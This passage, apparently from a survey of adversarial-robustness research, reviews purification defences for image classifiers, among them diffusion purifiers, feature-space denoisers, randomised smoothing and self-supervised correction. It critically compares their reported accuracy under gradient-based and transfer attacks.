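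Their plots of the loss support this. The loss rises steeply along the direction found by an attacker who knows the noise, and much less along the average direction found by an attacker who does not. In adversarially trained networks, the loss tends to stay flat in every direction.

Attackers are not normally allowed to know the random numbers, so 16.80% is not the defence's robust accuracy. A perturbation fitted to one draw may be harmless under the next. The test helps separate the effect of cleaning from that of randomness, and it suggests that cleaning alone would protect about a sixth of the images, or fewer under a stronger attack.

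Wang and colleagues tested purification more directly by adding random noise to an image several times, purifying each copy and comparing the results with the purified clean image. The output stayed within 2/255 of the purified clean image at few locations, and at many others it moved in the same direction whatever the sign of the noise. They infer that purifiers rarely restore the original and more often smooth a perturbation into a consistent change. They used random rather than adversarial noise, so this is only indirect evidence about attacks. A purifier also doesn't have to restore the original exactly, as long as the classifier gives the right answer.

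### Is secret randomness a fair defence?

Supporters of purification can reply that the source of the robustness does not matter if the attacker cannot predict the random numbers. Kerckhoffs' principle allows a system to have a secret key, and a purifier in effect draws a new key for every image. Ordinary gradient masking fails when the attacker finds a better way to compute the gradient, but against a purifier even a perfect estimate of the average gradient may not point in the direction that would do the most harm under the next random draw.

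Liu and colleagues provide some evidence for this. Perturbations they built to work against 128 known draws of the random numbers at once raised the loss much less than perturbations built for a single draw. They conclude that no single direction is harmful under every draw. But they used a one-step attack on 128 images, and a longer search might find perturbations that work under most draws. The table above gives some reason to expect this, since more steps and more draws lowered DiffPure's accuracy by another seven points.

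Randomness is less useful if the attacker can try again. DiffPure makes its prediction from a single random draw. Suppose a perturbed image fools it in 20% of draws. Testing the image once will usually miss the failure, but an attacker who submits it ten times has an 89% chance of causing at least one error. The defender could take a vote over many draws, as certified methods based on random noise do, but each draw requires another run of the purifier.

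Attacks on a random purifier also take a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues needed about seven days on eight graphics processors to run their longest attack on 1,024 ImageNet photographs, or about 1.3 processor-hours per image. This may deter some attackers, but faster attacks exist. Wang and colleagues computed perturbations on a simple diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps, at about 2.3 minutes per image, then tried them on eight other purifiers. The attacker had access to the classifier, an ordinary ResNet-50, but not to those eight purifiers or their random numbers.

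| Purifier | Errors under ordinary PGD on the classifier | Errors under the transferred attack |
|---|---|---|
| Blur (mean filter) | 31.4% | 94.2% |
| JPEG compression | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff (2024) | 5.0% | 58.0% |
| SSNI (2025) | 6.2% | 91.2% |

The test used 500 photographs that the systems classified correctly before the attack, and a perturbation budget of 4/255, half the usual one for CIFAR-10. Perturbations computed on the blur filter fooled DiffPure only 7.4% of the time, so the transfer depends on using a similar purifier. Different diffusion purifiers evidently fail to remove many of the same perturbations. The attacker averaged over only five draws of a different purifier and still caused errors on most of the images, which is strong evidence against relying on secret randomness.

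### Protection without retraining

The other argument for purification is that a defender can put one purifier in front of any classifier and need not retrain anything when a new attack appears. The first claim has good support. Liu and colleagues put the same small diffusion model in front of five classifiers with different architectures, and accuracy under an $\ell_2$ attack with a budget of 0.5 ranged only from 66.89% to 70.31%.

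DiffPure itself also remains accurate against $\ell_2$ attacks of this size. Nie and colleagues reported 78.58%, and Lee and Kim's stronger test gave 79.45%. Liu and colleagues measured 75.78% at $t^* = 0.1$, a setting that gave much weaker results against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. By comparison, the two-learner Generalist network, which trains on both norms, reached 68.1% under AutoAttack with about the same $\ell_2$ budget, though the attacks and networks differ.

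The worked example suggests why the results for the two norms differ so much. An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 becomes 1 on the diffusion model's scale, and after noising the shift is about three standard deviations, compared with ten for the full $\ell_\infty$ perturbation. A shift of three is small enough for the forward noise to hide a useful part of it. If the system classifies the noised clean image correctly in 99.9% of draws, it will still be correct in at least about 55% of draws after any perturbation of that length, whatever the reverse process does. The same calculation gives practically no guarantee for a full $\ell_\infty$ perturbation.

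The second half of the argument, that the purifier needs no change when a new attack appears, is much weaker. Most of DiffPure's apparent advantage against several kinds of attack depended on computing gradients with the adjoint method. Its 55.0% robust accuracy against spatial attacks was measured the same way, so it is probably too high as well.

DiffBreak, an attack Kassis and colleagues published in 2025, is a more serious problem. It makes gradual, large-scale changes to an image, guided by a measure of visual similarity instead of a norm. Natural images vary a great deal in the same way, so a purifier is unlikely to treat such changes as noise. *TARO* (2026) reports that DiffBreak reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure with a newer diffusion model to 0.0% on CIFAR-10.

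Because DiffBreak has no norm bound, this 0.0% is not comparable with the figures for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and it depends on how much visible change the tester accepts. When Wang and colleagues held DiffBreak to the same visual distance as their own attack and computed it on the simple purifier, it fooled DiffPure 53.0% of the time, less often than their attack did. Purifiers designed since then, including TARO, resist DiffBreak better. But an agnostic purifier should handle attacks outside the usual norms, and DiffPure's designers had already conceded that it could not handle colour changes.

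## Purifiers redesigned after the failures

Since better attacks exposed DiffPure's weaknesses, designers have tried searching directly for a more natural image, training the purifier on attacked images, and adding more noise while pulling the result back towards the input. They often report accuracies far above DiffPure's, but almost all of these were measured against the designers' own attacks, and the highest tend to come from tests with weaker attacks.

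### Searching for a more natural image

DiffPure adds noise once and then accepts whatever the reverse process produces. An optimising purifier instead looks for an image $x$ that is close to the attacked input $x_a$ and also probable under the diffusion model:

$$\min_x \; \frac{1}{2s^2}\|x - x_a\|_2^2 - \lambda \log p(x).$$

A diffusion model doesn't give the probability $p(x)$ directly, but it does give a gradient. Let $D(x,\sigma)$ be the best estimate of the clean image behind a noisy image $x$, where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise. Then

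$$D(x,\sigma) - x = \sigma^2\,\nabla_x \log p_\sigma(x),$$

where $p_\sigma$ is the distribution of clean images with that much noise added. A small step from an image towards its denoised version therefore makes it more probable. Score-Opt, a purifier from 2023, optimises the image in this way with one noise level at a time. *TARO* combines two:

1. Add a little noise to the current image and denoise it. This fine estimate $u_f$ keeps most of the detail but may also keep part of the perturbation.
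2. Add more noise to the same image and denoise it. This coarse estimate $u_c$ is smoother and loses more of both.
3. Compute the target $u_c + \gamma(u_f - u_c)$, usually with $\gamma = 1.4$.
4. Move the image a small step towards the target, and repeat the whole procedure 20 times.

Because $\gamma$ is greater than 1, the target exaggerates the detail that the fine estimate adds to the coarse one, which can also bring back adversarial noise. If the fine estimate keeps 30% of a perturbation and the coarse one keeps 10%, the target contains $0.1 + 1.4 \times 0.2 = 38\%$ of it. With $\gamma = 3$, robust accuracy fell to 55.8% in one of the paper's tests, although clean accuracy was still 91.5%.

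The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with all rows using the WideResNet-28-10 classifier architecture. AAOpt, an earlier purifier from the same researchers, adds a second model that learns from generated attacks what adversarial perturbations look like. The last row combines that second model with TARO.

| Purifier | PGD, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | PGD, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | AutoAttack, full gradients |
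|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 51.3% | 82.1% | not given |
| Score-Opt | 65.0% | 79.1% | 74.2% |
| AAOpt | 85.1% | 86.4% | 85.5% |
| TARO | 88.3% | 69.2% | 71.1% |
| TARO with AAOpt's perturbation model | 86.9% | 88.2% | 87.5% |

TARO's 88.3% against the $\ell_\infty$ attack is suspicious. A full $\ell_\infty$ perturbation at 8/255 is more than three times as long as an $\ell_2$ perturbation of 0.5, and every other purifier in the table does worse against the $\ell_\infty$ attack than against the $\ell_2$ attack. TARO does 19 points better, which suggests that the $\ell_\infty$ attack missed adversarial examples.

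The attack's gradients may explain this. An optimising purifier takes steps of the form $z_{k+1} = z_k - \eta \nabla L(z_k)$, and the derivative of one step is

$$\frac{\partial z_{k+1}}{\partial z_k} = I - \eta \nabla^2 L(z_k).$$

If the attacker's code treats $\nabla L$ as a constant, as the machine-learning library PyTorch does by default, the last term vanishes and the step appears to copy its input. When TARO's designers corrected this error in tests of a purifier that works in an embedding space, the purifier's accuracy fell from a reported 91.1% to 0.0%.

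Their own PGD tests used a one-step approximation to the gradient, while the AutoAttack test in the last column differentiated through every step. They do not state the norm for the AutoAttack test. If it was $\ell_\infty$, the better gradients lowered TARO's accuracy by 17 points, to about the level of the older Score-Opt. The test used only 128 images, so the three-point difference between TARO and Score-Opt could be due to chance.

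The versions with a perturbation model were much more robust, but they are no longer fully attack-agnostic, because that model learns from attacks. They also resisted DiffBreak, which had reduced DiffPure to 0.0% accuracy. AAOpt kept 85.4% accuracy and the combined version 90.1%, on 64 images in each of three trials. *TARO* gives no DiffBreak result for the version without the perturbation model. DiffBreak also did less damage than AutoAttack, which is odd for an attack without a norm bound, so it may need adapting to this kind of purifier.

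The best evidence that plain TARO handles unseen noise comes from images that were not attacked. Across five kinds of ordinary image damage, it raised average accuracy from 76.3% to 89.1%. Accuracy rose from 45.6% to 92.0% on images with Gaussian noise but fell from 93.8% to 91.3% on those with altered brightness. The version with the perturbation model averaged 87.4%, so learning about attacks did not help here.

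Five steps on a batch of 128 images took 1.38 seconds on an A100 GPU. The main tests used 20 steps and 20 random draws per image, which works out to about 0.9 seconds per prediction.

### Masking and rebuilding

A masked autoencoder is a network that learns to fill in hidden patches of an image from the visible ones. It uses attention to weight the visible patches by how much they matter for each hidden one. In *AMRM-Pure*, Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that adversarial noise disrupts this process. In one example, the network rebuilt a hole in a roll of tape mainly from a similar hole and nearby patches. After an attack, it gave weight to distant patches with different colours and shapes.

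Ideally, a purifier would restore the attention pattern of the clean image, but it doesn't have that image. Dou and colleagues instead change the input to lower the reconstruction loss $L_{\text{rec}}$, the squared error on the hidden patches. They use sign steps as PGD does, but to reduce a loss:

$$x^{s} = \mathrm{clip}\left(x^{s-1} - \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L_{\text{rec}}(x^{s-1})\big),\; \eta\right).$$

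The clipping threshold $\eta$ keeps the result close to the input. The method's theoretical support is a lower bound on the reconstruction loss that rises with the change in attention. A low enough loss would therefore limit how far the attention can be from the clean pattern, but the bound contains constants that could make that limit very loose. The bound also doesn't involve the label, and a natural image of the wrong class can have a low reconstruction loss too.

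They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 200 steps of PGD, 20 random draws per step and exact gradients, which is a much better test than TARO's main one. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 40.5% with an ordinary masked autoencoder, slightly below the 42.2% they list for DiffPure. It was 50.6% with MaskDiT, a diffusion model that also learns from masked images.

Part of that second result comes from the search rather than the model. When Dou and colleagues used the same MaskDiT to add and remove noise, as DiffPure does, accuracy was 43.0%, so the search added 7.6 points. The search took 32.9 seconds for a batch of 32 images, compared with 12.4 seconds for DiffPure.

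They also designed an attack that looks for misclassified images with a low reconstruction loss. Even with most of the weight on misclassification, it left accuracy at 87.2%, far higher than PGD did. With all the weight on misclassification, the attack should become an ordinary attack on the classification loss. The gap suggests that this version was poorly tuned or did not use the purifier's full gradient, so its failure is weak evidence of robustness.

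### Training the purifier on attacked images

A diffusion model or masked autoencoder learns only from natural images, so nothing in its training teaches it which errors matter to the classifier. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, addressed this by training the purifier $g$ on attacks while leaving the classifier $f$ unchanged. Before purification, a random transform $t$ damages the input. The most successful version adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 and then deletes small square patches at random, with a missing rate of 25%. The purifier, a GAN, rebuilds the image. For an image $x'$ from a one-step gradient attack, the training loss is

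$$L_{\text{gen}}(x') + 0.1 \cdot \mathrm{CE}\big(f(g(t(x'))),\, y\big).$$

The generative loss $L_{\text{gen}}$ rewards realistic output but, as written, also rewards similarity to the *attacked* image, so only the classification term discourages the purifier from reproducing the perturbation. AToP therefore trains the purifier to make the noise harmless to one classifier, which may not require removing all of it.

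With a WideResNet-28-10, this training raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 59.6% to 72.9%. Accuracy under an $\ell_2$ attack with a budget of 0.5 rose even more, from 63.7% to 80.5%, even though training did not use that norm. With a ResNet-50, Lin and colleagues reported 71.2% against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, 73.4% against $\ell_2$ attacks with a budget of 1, and 56.4% against attacks that shift pixels. These results are one to three points above those DiffPure originally reported, which attacks with better gradients later lowered.

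Another test suggests that some of the gain isn't added robustness. With a ResNet-18 and 20 steps of PGD at an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, training on attacked images raised robust accuracy from 63.1% to 68.8%, but it also raised clean accuracy from 84.2% to 90.0%. As a share of clean accuracy, robust accuracy rose only from 75% to 76%, so most of the improvement here could come from better reconstructions of all images, attacked or not. Lin and colleagues found that clean accuracy was highest after fine-tuning on clean images and robust accuracy was highest after fine-tuning on attacked images.

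Training a diffusion purifier in this way takes far longer because the gradient has to pass through many denoising steps. Lin and colleagues needed 144 minutes to generate 1,000 images and fine-tune a diffusion model on them, compared with 62 seconds for their GAN. ADBM, the adversarial diffusion bridge, trains a diffusion model to recover the clean original from an attacked image with added noise. Dou and colleagues fine-tuned their purifiers in two stages, first generating attacks on the whole system and then training the purifier to lower the classifier's loss on the attacked images.

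The table gives their CIFAR-10 results. Both ADBM and the fine-tuned purifier were trained only on $\ell_\infty$ attacks, so the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ columns show their performance on unseen norms.

| Purifier | $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | $\ell_1$ 12 | $\ell_2$ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |
| AMRM-Pure with MaskDiT | 50.6% | not given | 64.5% |
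| AMRM-Pure with MaskDiT, fine-tuned on attacks | 62.1% | 65.1% | 73.6% |

ADBM gained 5.5 points over DiffPure on the norm used in training, 5.3 on $\ell_1$ and 2.5 on $\ell_2$. Fine-tuning the MaskDiT purifier added 11.5 points on $\ell_\infty$ and 9 on $\ell_2$. Training these purifiers on one norm evidently doesn't make them worse on others, though it sometimes does for classifiers. This is likely because a purifier still has to produce a natural image, whatever attacks it was trained on.

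The exact figures for the fine-tuned purifier are uncertain. Dou and colleagues say they used a large classifier, WideResNet-70-16, for the unseen-norm comparison on CIFAR-10, but they report the same 73.6% for the smaller WideResNet-28-10. Elsewhere they give both 75.5% and 69.6% for the larger classifier under PGD with the same $\ell_2$ budget. Robust accuracy also depends heavily on the number of time steps. At 8/255, it was 51.3% with 20 steps, 62.1% with 25 and 58.2% with 30, and they report the best of these as the main result.

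The comparison with adversarial training also depends on the attack. Under AutoAttack, the fine-tuned purifier scored 75.8%, while the best of three adversarially trained networks with the same architecture scored 63.4%. But PGD reduced the purifier's score to 62.1%. An attacker would use whichever attack works better, so these results don't show an advantage for the purifier.

Fine-tuning also makes the purifier partly specific to one classifier. When Dou and colleagues tuned a purifier for a WideResNet-28-10 and then used it with a WideResNet-70-16, $\ell_\infty$ accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 63.9% for a purifier tuned for the larger network. With a ResNet-50, it was 54.2%. Both transfer results are still well above DiffPure's, so most of the benefit carries over. But unlike DiffPure, fine-tuning requires class labels, a classifier to train against and a choice of training attack.

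### More noise and a pull towards the input

The guided purifier from 2022 tried to preserve the content of the image by pulling it towards the input during the reverse process. When the input is an attacked image, this can restore the perturbation. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, add more noise than DiffPure does and pull towards a random point at a chosen distance from the input:

$$\bar x = x_a + r\,\frac{v}{\|v\|_2}, \qquad \kappa_{\min} \le r \le \kappa_{\max},$$

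where $v$ is Gaussian noise. At each reverse step, the method mixes the diffusion model's update with a move towards $\bar x$. The pull weakens as the noise decreases and stops before the end, leaving the last steps to the diffusion model alone. NADD also adds fresh noise during the reverse process.

The random distance is meant to keep the result close enough to preserve the object but far enough to lose the perturbation. But a random move of length $r$ typically shifts a CIFAR-10 image by only about $r/55$ in the direction of any particular perturbation, so the target $\bar x$ still contains nearly all of the adversarial noise. If NADD removes that noise, it must do so through the diffusion steps.

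The accompanying theorem doesn't settle this. It shows that a strong enough pull keeps the image within $\kappa_{\max}$ of the input with high probability. But the input is the attacked image, so staying near it doesn't guarantee the right label. The theorem's lower bound on the chance that the image is also at least $\kappa_{\min}$ away is $1/(2\sqrt{2\pi}N)$ for $N$ steps, or about 0.7% for the 29 steps used on ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues conjecture that the extra noise helps by deceiving attackers who rely on estimates from the diffusion model, which would make NADD another defence based largely on randomness.

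NADD reached 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, and Nguyen and colleagues report that this is 2.07 points above the previous best. They say it also beats adversarial training, but that can only be true among comparable classifiers, since the leading adversarially trained network on RobustBench reaches 62.12% at the same perturbation size.

The gain in speed is clearer. NADD uses a diffusion model designed for fewer steps and purifies an ImageNet photograph in 1.08 seconds on an H100 graphics processor. DiffPure takes 4.13 seconds, and Lee and Kim's purifier, which runs the diffusion model eight times, takes 46.98 seconds. A shorter process also makes attacks easier to test properly, because the tester can compute gradients through all the steps.

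### A guarantee from noise, denoising and a vote

Randomised smoothing uses noise to prove robustness rather than inferring it from failed attacks. The system adds Gaussian noise $\xi$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the input $x$, classifies each copy with $f$, and returns the most common answer. In denoised smoothing, a denoiser $D$ cleans each copy before it is classified, so each vote is $f(D(x+\xi))$.

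Suppose class A wins a vote with probability $p > 1/2$ when the input is $x$. An attacker who adds $\delta$ moves the centre of the noise from $x$ to $x+\delta$. In the worst case over all possible classifiers and denoisers, the noisy images labelled A form the set that has probability $p$ before the move and the smallest possible probability after it. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this set is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$.

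For the set to have probability $p$, the boundary must be at a distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The attack moves the centre towards it by $\|\delta\|_2$. The probability of class A is therefore still at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

This is above one half, and class A must still win, as long as

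$$\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published this certified radius in 2019. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is $0.25 \times 2.33 \approx 0.58$. In practice $p$ is not known exactly, so the system estimates a lower limit by sampling. If all 100 votes agree, the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is about 0.933 and the radius is 0.37. With 100,000 unanimous votes, the radius rises to 0.95. A large certificate therefore takes many passes through both networks, while a Lipschitz network needs only one.

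The denoiser must keep $p$ high, because an ordinary classifier does badly on images with this much noise. A poor denoiser makes the radius smaller but cannot make the certificate false. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Nicholas Carlini and co-workers used existing diffusion models as denoisers, without retraining them or the classifier. They chose the diffusion time at which the ratio of noise to image matches $\sigma$, and denoised in a single step. They certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet for $\ell_2$ perturbations of up to 0.5, 14 points above the previous best. LipNeXt's 41.2% is for perturbations of only up to 0.14, though it does not rely on a large pretrained classifier.

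The proof uses no property of the attack except the length of $\delta$, so the guarantee covers every attack algorithm, including those not yet invented. It also holds against an attacker who averages over the purifier's random numbers, because the proof bounds the probability of a correct vote over all possible draws. But the proof depends on Gaussian noise having the same strength in every direction, which makes Euclidean length the natural measure of an attack.

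As with Lipschitz certificates, the guarantee is weak for other norms. On an ImageNet input, an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 covers $\ell_\infty$ changes of only about a third of one brightness level. It covers $\ell_1$ changes totaling at most 0.5, far below the budget of 12 in Dou and colleagues' tests. Blurring the image or shifting it by a few pixels can easily exceed the radius.

The defender also has to choose $\sigma$ without knowing the budget. Doubling $\sigma$ from 0.25 to 0.5 would double the radius if $p$ stayed the same, but stronger noise hides more of the image, which can lower $p$. If $p$ fell from 0.99 to 0.85, the radius would shrink slightly, from 0.58 to 0.52.

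## Removing noise from hidden activations

Most of the purifiers described so far try to restore a natural-looking image. The purifiers in this section try to restore the classifier's hidden activations, either by changing the image until its activations look clean or by correcting the activations themselves. They do well against attacks that ignore the correction, but in most tests where the attacker computed gradients through it, the classifier kept little or no accuracy.

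### Pixel error and feature error

If a denoiser leaves a small residue $r$ in the image, the representation changes by roughly $Jr$, where $J$ is the matrix that describes how the network stretches small changes. A denoiser trained on pixels minimises the length of $r$, but the prediction depends on $Jr$. In the earlier example of a layer with stretch factors of 10 in ten directions and 0.5 in the rest, a residue of length 0.1 in one of the ten strong directions causes a feature error of 1, while a residue of length 1 in a weak direction causes an error of 0.5. The pixel loss is lower for the first residue, even though its feature error is twice as large.

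In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) trained a U-net, a network that passes fine detail from its early layers directly to its late ones, to remove adversarial noise from ImageNet photographs. When trained with a pixel loss, it removed about 62% of the pixel error at a budget of 16/255, but accuracy fell slightly. The remaining noise grew through the classifier's layers until its effect at the top was close to that of the original attack.

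Their solution was to compare activations instead. If $D$ is the denoiser, $x'$ the attacked image and $f_l$ the activations of layer $l$ in a fixed classifier, the loss is

$$\|f_l(D(x')) - f_l(x)\|_1.$$

They tried two targets, the last convolutional layer and the class scores. Neither version needs class labels, but both need pairs of clean and attacked images. They made 210,000 attacked images from 30,000 photographs, using one-step and short iterative attacks.

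| Denoiser | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% |
| Plain autoencoder, pixel loss | 58.3% | 51.4% | 36.7% |
| U-net, pixel loss | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% |
| U-net, last convolutional layer | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% |
| U-net, class scores | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% |

The plain autoencoder left more than twice as much pixel error as the U-net with the same loss, but gave much better accuracy under attack. The denoiser trained on class scores produced images with more pixel noise than the attacked ones. Liao and colleagues concluded that it partly removes the perturbation and partly adds a helpful one. The denoiser also worked for a classifier it wasn't trained with, raising a ResNet's accuracy at 16/255 from 38.4% to 71.7%, compared with 72.9% for a denoiser trained with that ResNet.

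The denoiser also handled some attacks that were missing from its training. Accuracy was 72.2% at 16/255 when the perturbations came from a network that had supplied no training images, though the denoiser had seen the attack algorithms in training. In a harder test, a 2017 competition with 156 attacks from other teams, a system built on these denoisers came first among 107 entries.

None of these attacks took the denoiser into account, including the one Liao and colleagues call white-box, which has full access only to the classifier. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran ordinary PGD through the released denoiser and classifier together. At a perturbation size of 4/255, accuracy fell to 0%, and they could make the classifier output any wrong class they chose. They needed no special technique because the denoiser is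 a differentiable network without randomness.

A feature loss makes $Jr$ small for the training perturbations, but it does not limit how much a new perturbation can change the denoiser's output. The denoiser also adds layers that an attacker can exploit.

### Choosing which features to restore

A loss on the whole representation gives equal weight to features that the output layer ignores. Zhou, Wang and colleagues, in *Removing Adversarial Noise in Class Activation Feature Space*, instead multiply each feature map by its output weight for the predicted class $c$:

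$$\Phi(x) = \big(w_c^1 f^1(x), \dots, w_c^K f^K(x)\big).$$

Here $f^k$ is the $k$-th map in the last convolutional layer. If a network averages its maps before the output layer, averaging each of these products over its locations and adding the results gives the score of class $c$, up to an additive constant. The products therefore show which locations in the maps contribute to the prediction.

Training alternates between an attack and a denoiser $C$. The attack searches for the perturbed image $x'$, within 8/255 of the original $x$, that most increases $\|\Phi(x') - \Phi(x)\|_2$, and the denoiser learns to reduce $\|\Phi(C(x')) - \Phi(x)\|_2$. A second loss term rewards realistic images. Of the two versions, the one that compares feature maps and class weights separately works better than the one that compares their products.

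On CIFAR-10, this denoiser gave a VGG-19 classifier 87.2% accuracy under PGD and 88.2% under AutoAttack. It had not trained on either attack, but both had the same norm and budget as the training attack, so they were not very different from it. Accuracy was 81.8% against an attack that shifts pixels and 64.4% against one that moves brightness between neighbouring pixels. Accuracy also dropped considerably when the $\ell_\infty$ budget rose above 12/255. Replacing the feature loss with a pixel loss made the denoiser much weaker, which supports using features as the target.

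An earlier denoiser from an overlapping group, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) describe in *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features*, tries to find what different attacks leave unchanged. An encoder $E$ turns the attacked image into a code, and a decoder $G$ rebuilds the clean image from it. A third network, the discriminator, tries to tell from the code which of $K$ training attacks produced the image. The encoder's loss is

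$$\|G(E(x')) - x\|_2^2 + \lambda_1 L_{\text{att}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{nor}}.$$

$L_{\text{att}}$ is lowest when the discriminator gives every attack a probability of $1/K$. $L_{\text{nor}}$ pulls the codes for each attack towards the same Gaussian distribution, which should help with attacks unlike those in training. The decoder's loss combines the squared error with a term that rewards realistic images.

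A code can hide the type of attack and still carry the attack's effect. If every training attack moves the code in the same harmful direction, the discriminator cannot use that movement to tell the attacks apart, so $L_{\text{att}}$ does not penalize it. Only the reconstruction term does, and it measures error in pixels.

After training on two kinds of PGD, the denoiser also protected a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 against unfamiliar attacks. Accuracy was 61.1% under AutoAttack and 63.2% under the pixel-shifting attack, compared with 61.3% under one of the PGD attacks used in training. On MNIST, accuracy was 97.6% under AutoAttack and 90.9% under the pixel-shifting attack. Replacing one of the two kinds of PGD in the training set with the pixel-shifting attack raised accuracy under that attack to 93.5% but lowered accuracy under the remaining kind of PGD from 98.2% to 96.3%.

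Both groups also ran attacks through their denoisers. The table compares the results with those of attacks that ignored the denoiser.

| Denoiser | Test | Attack ignores denoiser | Attack goes through denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class scores | ImageNet, 4/255 | 75.2% | 0% |
| Class activation features | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.2% | 4.8% |
| Attack-invariant features | MNIST, 0.3 | 98.7% | 41.5% |

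The attack on the third denoiser targeted chosen wrong classes and ran for only 40 steps, so a better attack might lower the accuracy below 41.5%. Accuracy was 0.05% at a budget of 0.5, but a budget that large lets an attacker turn any digit uniformly grey.

Both groups also tried a common shortcut, computing gradients as if the purifier left its input unchanged. Against the class activation denoiser, this left 48.8% accuracy, ten times as much as the direct attack, so the shortcut makes a differentiable purifier like this one look much safer than it is. On CIFAR-10, the only attack on the attack-invariant denoiser that took the defence into account used the same shortcut. It left 39.3% accuracy, which is probably also too high.

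### Separating the image from the perturbation

Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Adversarial Purification through Representation Disentanglement* that a denoiser with one branch tends to overfit to the training perturbations, because these depend on the content of the image. They give the perturbation a separate branch, much like training losses that split a classifier's representation into robust and non-robust parts. The purifier $P$ restores the clean image. A second network $R$ must rebuild the attacked image from the internal codes of both networks, and $R$'s code should contain the perturbation.

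If $F$ is a layer of a fixed, pre-trained network and $P_e$ is the purifier's encoder, the purifier's loss is

$$\|F(P(x')) - F(x)\|_1 + 0.01\,\|P(x') - x\|_1 + 0.1\,\|P_e(x') - P_e(x)\|_1,$$

plus a small term for realism. $R$ minimises the same feature and pixel distances between its output and $x'$. The training attack maximises the change in $F$, so it requires neither labels nor the classifier that the purifier will protect. At test time, only $P$ runs. When Bai and colleagues removed one term at a time, leaving out the feature term did the most damage.

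They tested the purifier against perturbations of 16/255 that attackers had computed on other networks. When the perturbations were computed on four networks at once, the purifier's average error over five attacks was 14.9%, compared with 26.2% for Liao and colleagues' denoiser. Under a one-step attack, the errors were similar, at 5.5% for the purifier and 4.0% for the denoiser. Under an attack that combines gradients from shifted copies of the image, the purifier's error was 26.2% and the denoiser's was 68.2%. The denoiser had been trained on one-step attacks but not on this one, so its protection seems fairly specific to the attacks used in training. In all these tests, the classifier being protected already had some adversarial training.

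The evidence that the defence works against an attacker who knows the purifier is weaker. In one test, the attacker computed perturbations through a different purifier, and accuracy for one classifier fell from 71.5% to 64.6%. In the only test with full access, Bai and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the defence and reported 71.3% accuracy under ten steps of PGD aimed at chosen wrong classes. Ten steps are few, especially against a random defence. Bai and colleagues do not mention averaging gradients over the noise or report a full-access attack on the version without noise.

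A denoiser can make a robust classifier less robust. Suppose a classifier withstands changes of up to 8/255, but the denoiser in front of it can turn an 8/255 change in its input into a 20/255 change in its output. An attacker can then produce images that the classifier was never trained to withstand. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliminating Adversarial Noise via Information Discard and Robust Representation Restoration*, try to prevent this when the attacker has full access to the defence. They cover the image with complementary masks, so that each hides what the other shows, and train denoisers to restore the robust features from what remains. The masks are meant to break up the spatial pattern of the noise before denoising. They report competitive accuracy under such attacks and say that the method reverses the loss of robustness. Masking also discards real information, so the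 denoiser has to fill in some features from what it has learned about other images.

### Using a second task to correct the input

All of these denoisers need attacked images for training. *Online Adversarial Purification Based on Self-Supervised Learning* (Shi, Holtz and Mishne, 2021) introduces SOAP, which does not need them. SOAP trains a network on classification and on a second task that needs no labels, using the same representation for both. An attack that disturbs the representation should also make the network worse at the second task. At test time, SOAP can measure the network's loss on that task and change the image to reduce it.

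They used three such tasks:

- For MNIST, the network reconstructs the image from its representation.
- For CIFAR, it can predict whether the image has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees.
- It can also give the same class scores to two altered copies of the image, with a loss of $\|z(a_1(x)) - z(a_2(x))\|_2^2$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are changes such as cropping and flipping.

The correction $\delta$ starts at zero. Each step then computes

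$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\left(\delta - \gamma\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L_{\text{aux}}(x_a + \delta)\big),\; \epsilon_{\text{pfy}}\right),$$

where $L_{\text{aux}}$ is the loss on the second task. This is PGD run in reverse. The system takes five steps, with $\gamma = 4/255$ on CIFAR and 0.1 on MNIST. To set the limit $\epsilon_{\text{pfy}}$ without knowing the attacker's budget, it tries a range of values for each image and keeps the smallest one that gives the lowest loss. On average, the loss stopped falling at a limit slightly above the true budget.

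These are results for a WideResNet-28 on CIFAR-10. The last column shows results under an attack that looks for the smallest $\ell_2$ change, up to a length of 2, that causes an error.

| Network | Clean | PGD, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | Smallest $\ell_2$ change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.9% | 41.5% | 2.1% |
| Consistency task, no correction | 93.4% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Consistency task, with correction | 91.9% | 53.6% | 80.3% |
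| Rotation task, with correction | 90.9% | 51.9% | 83.0% |

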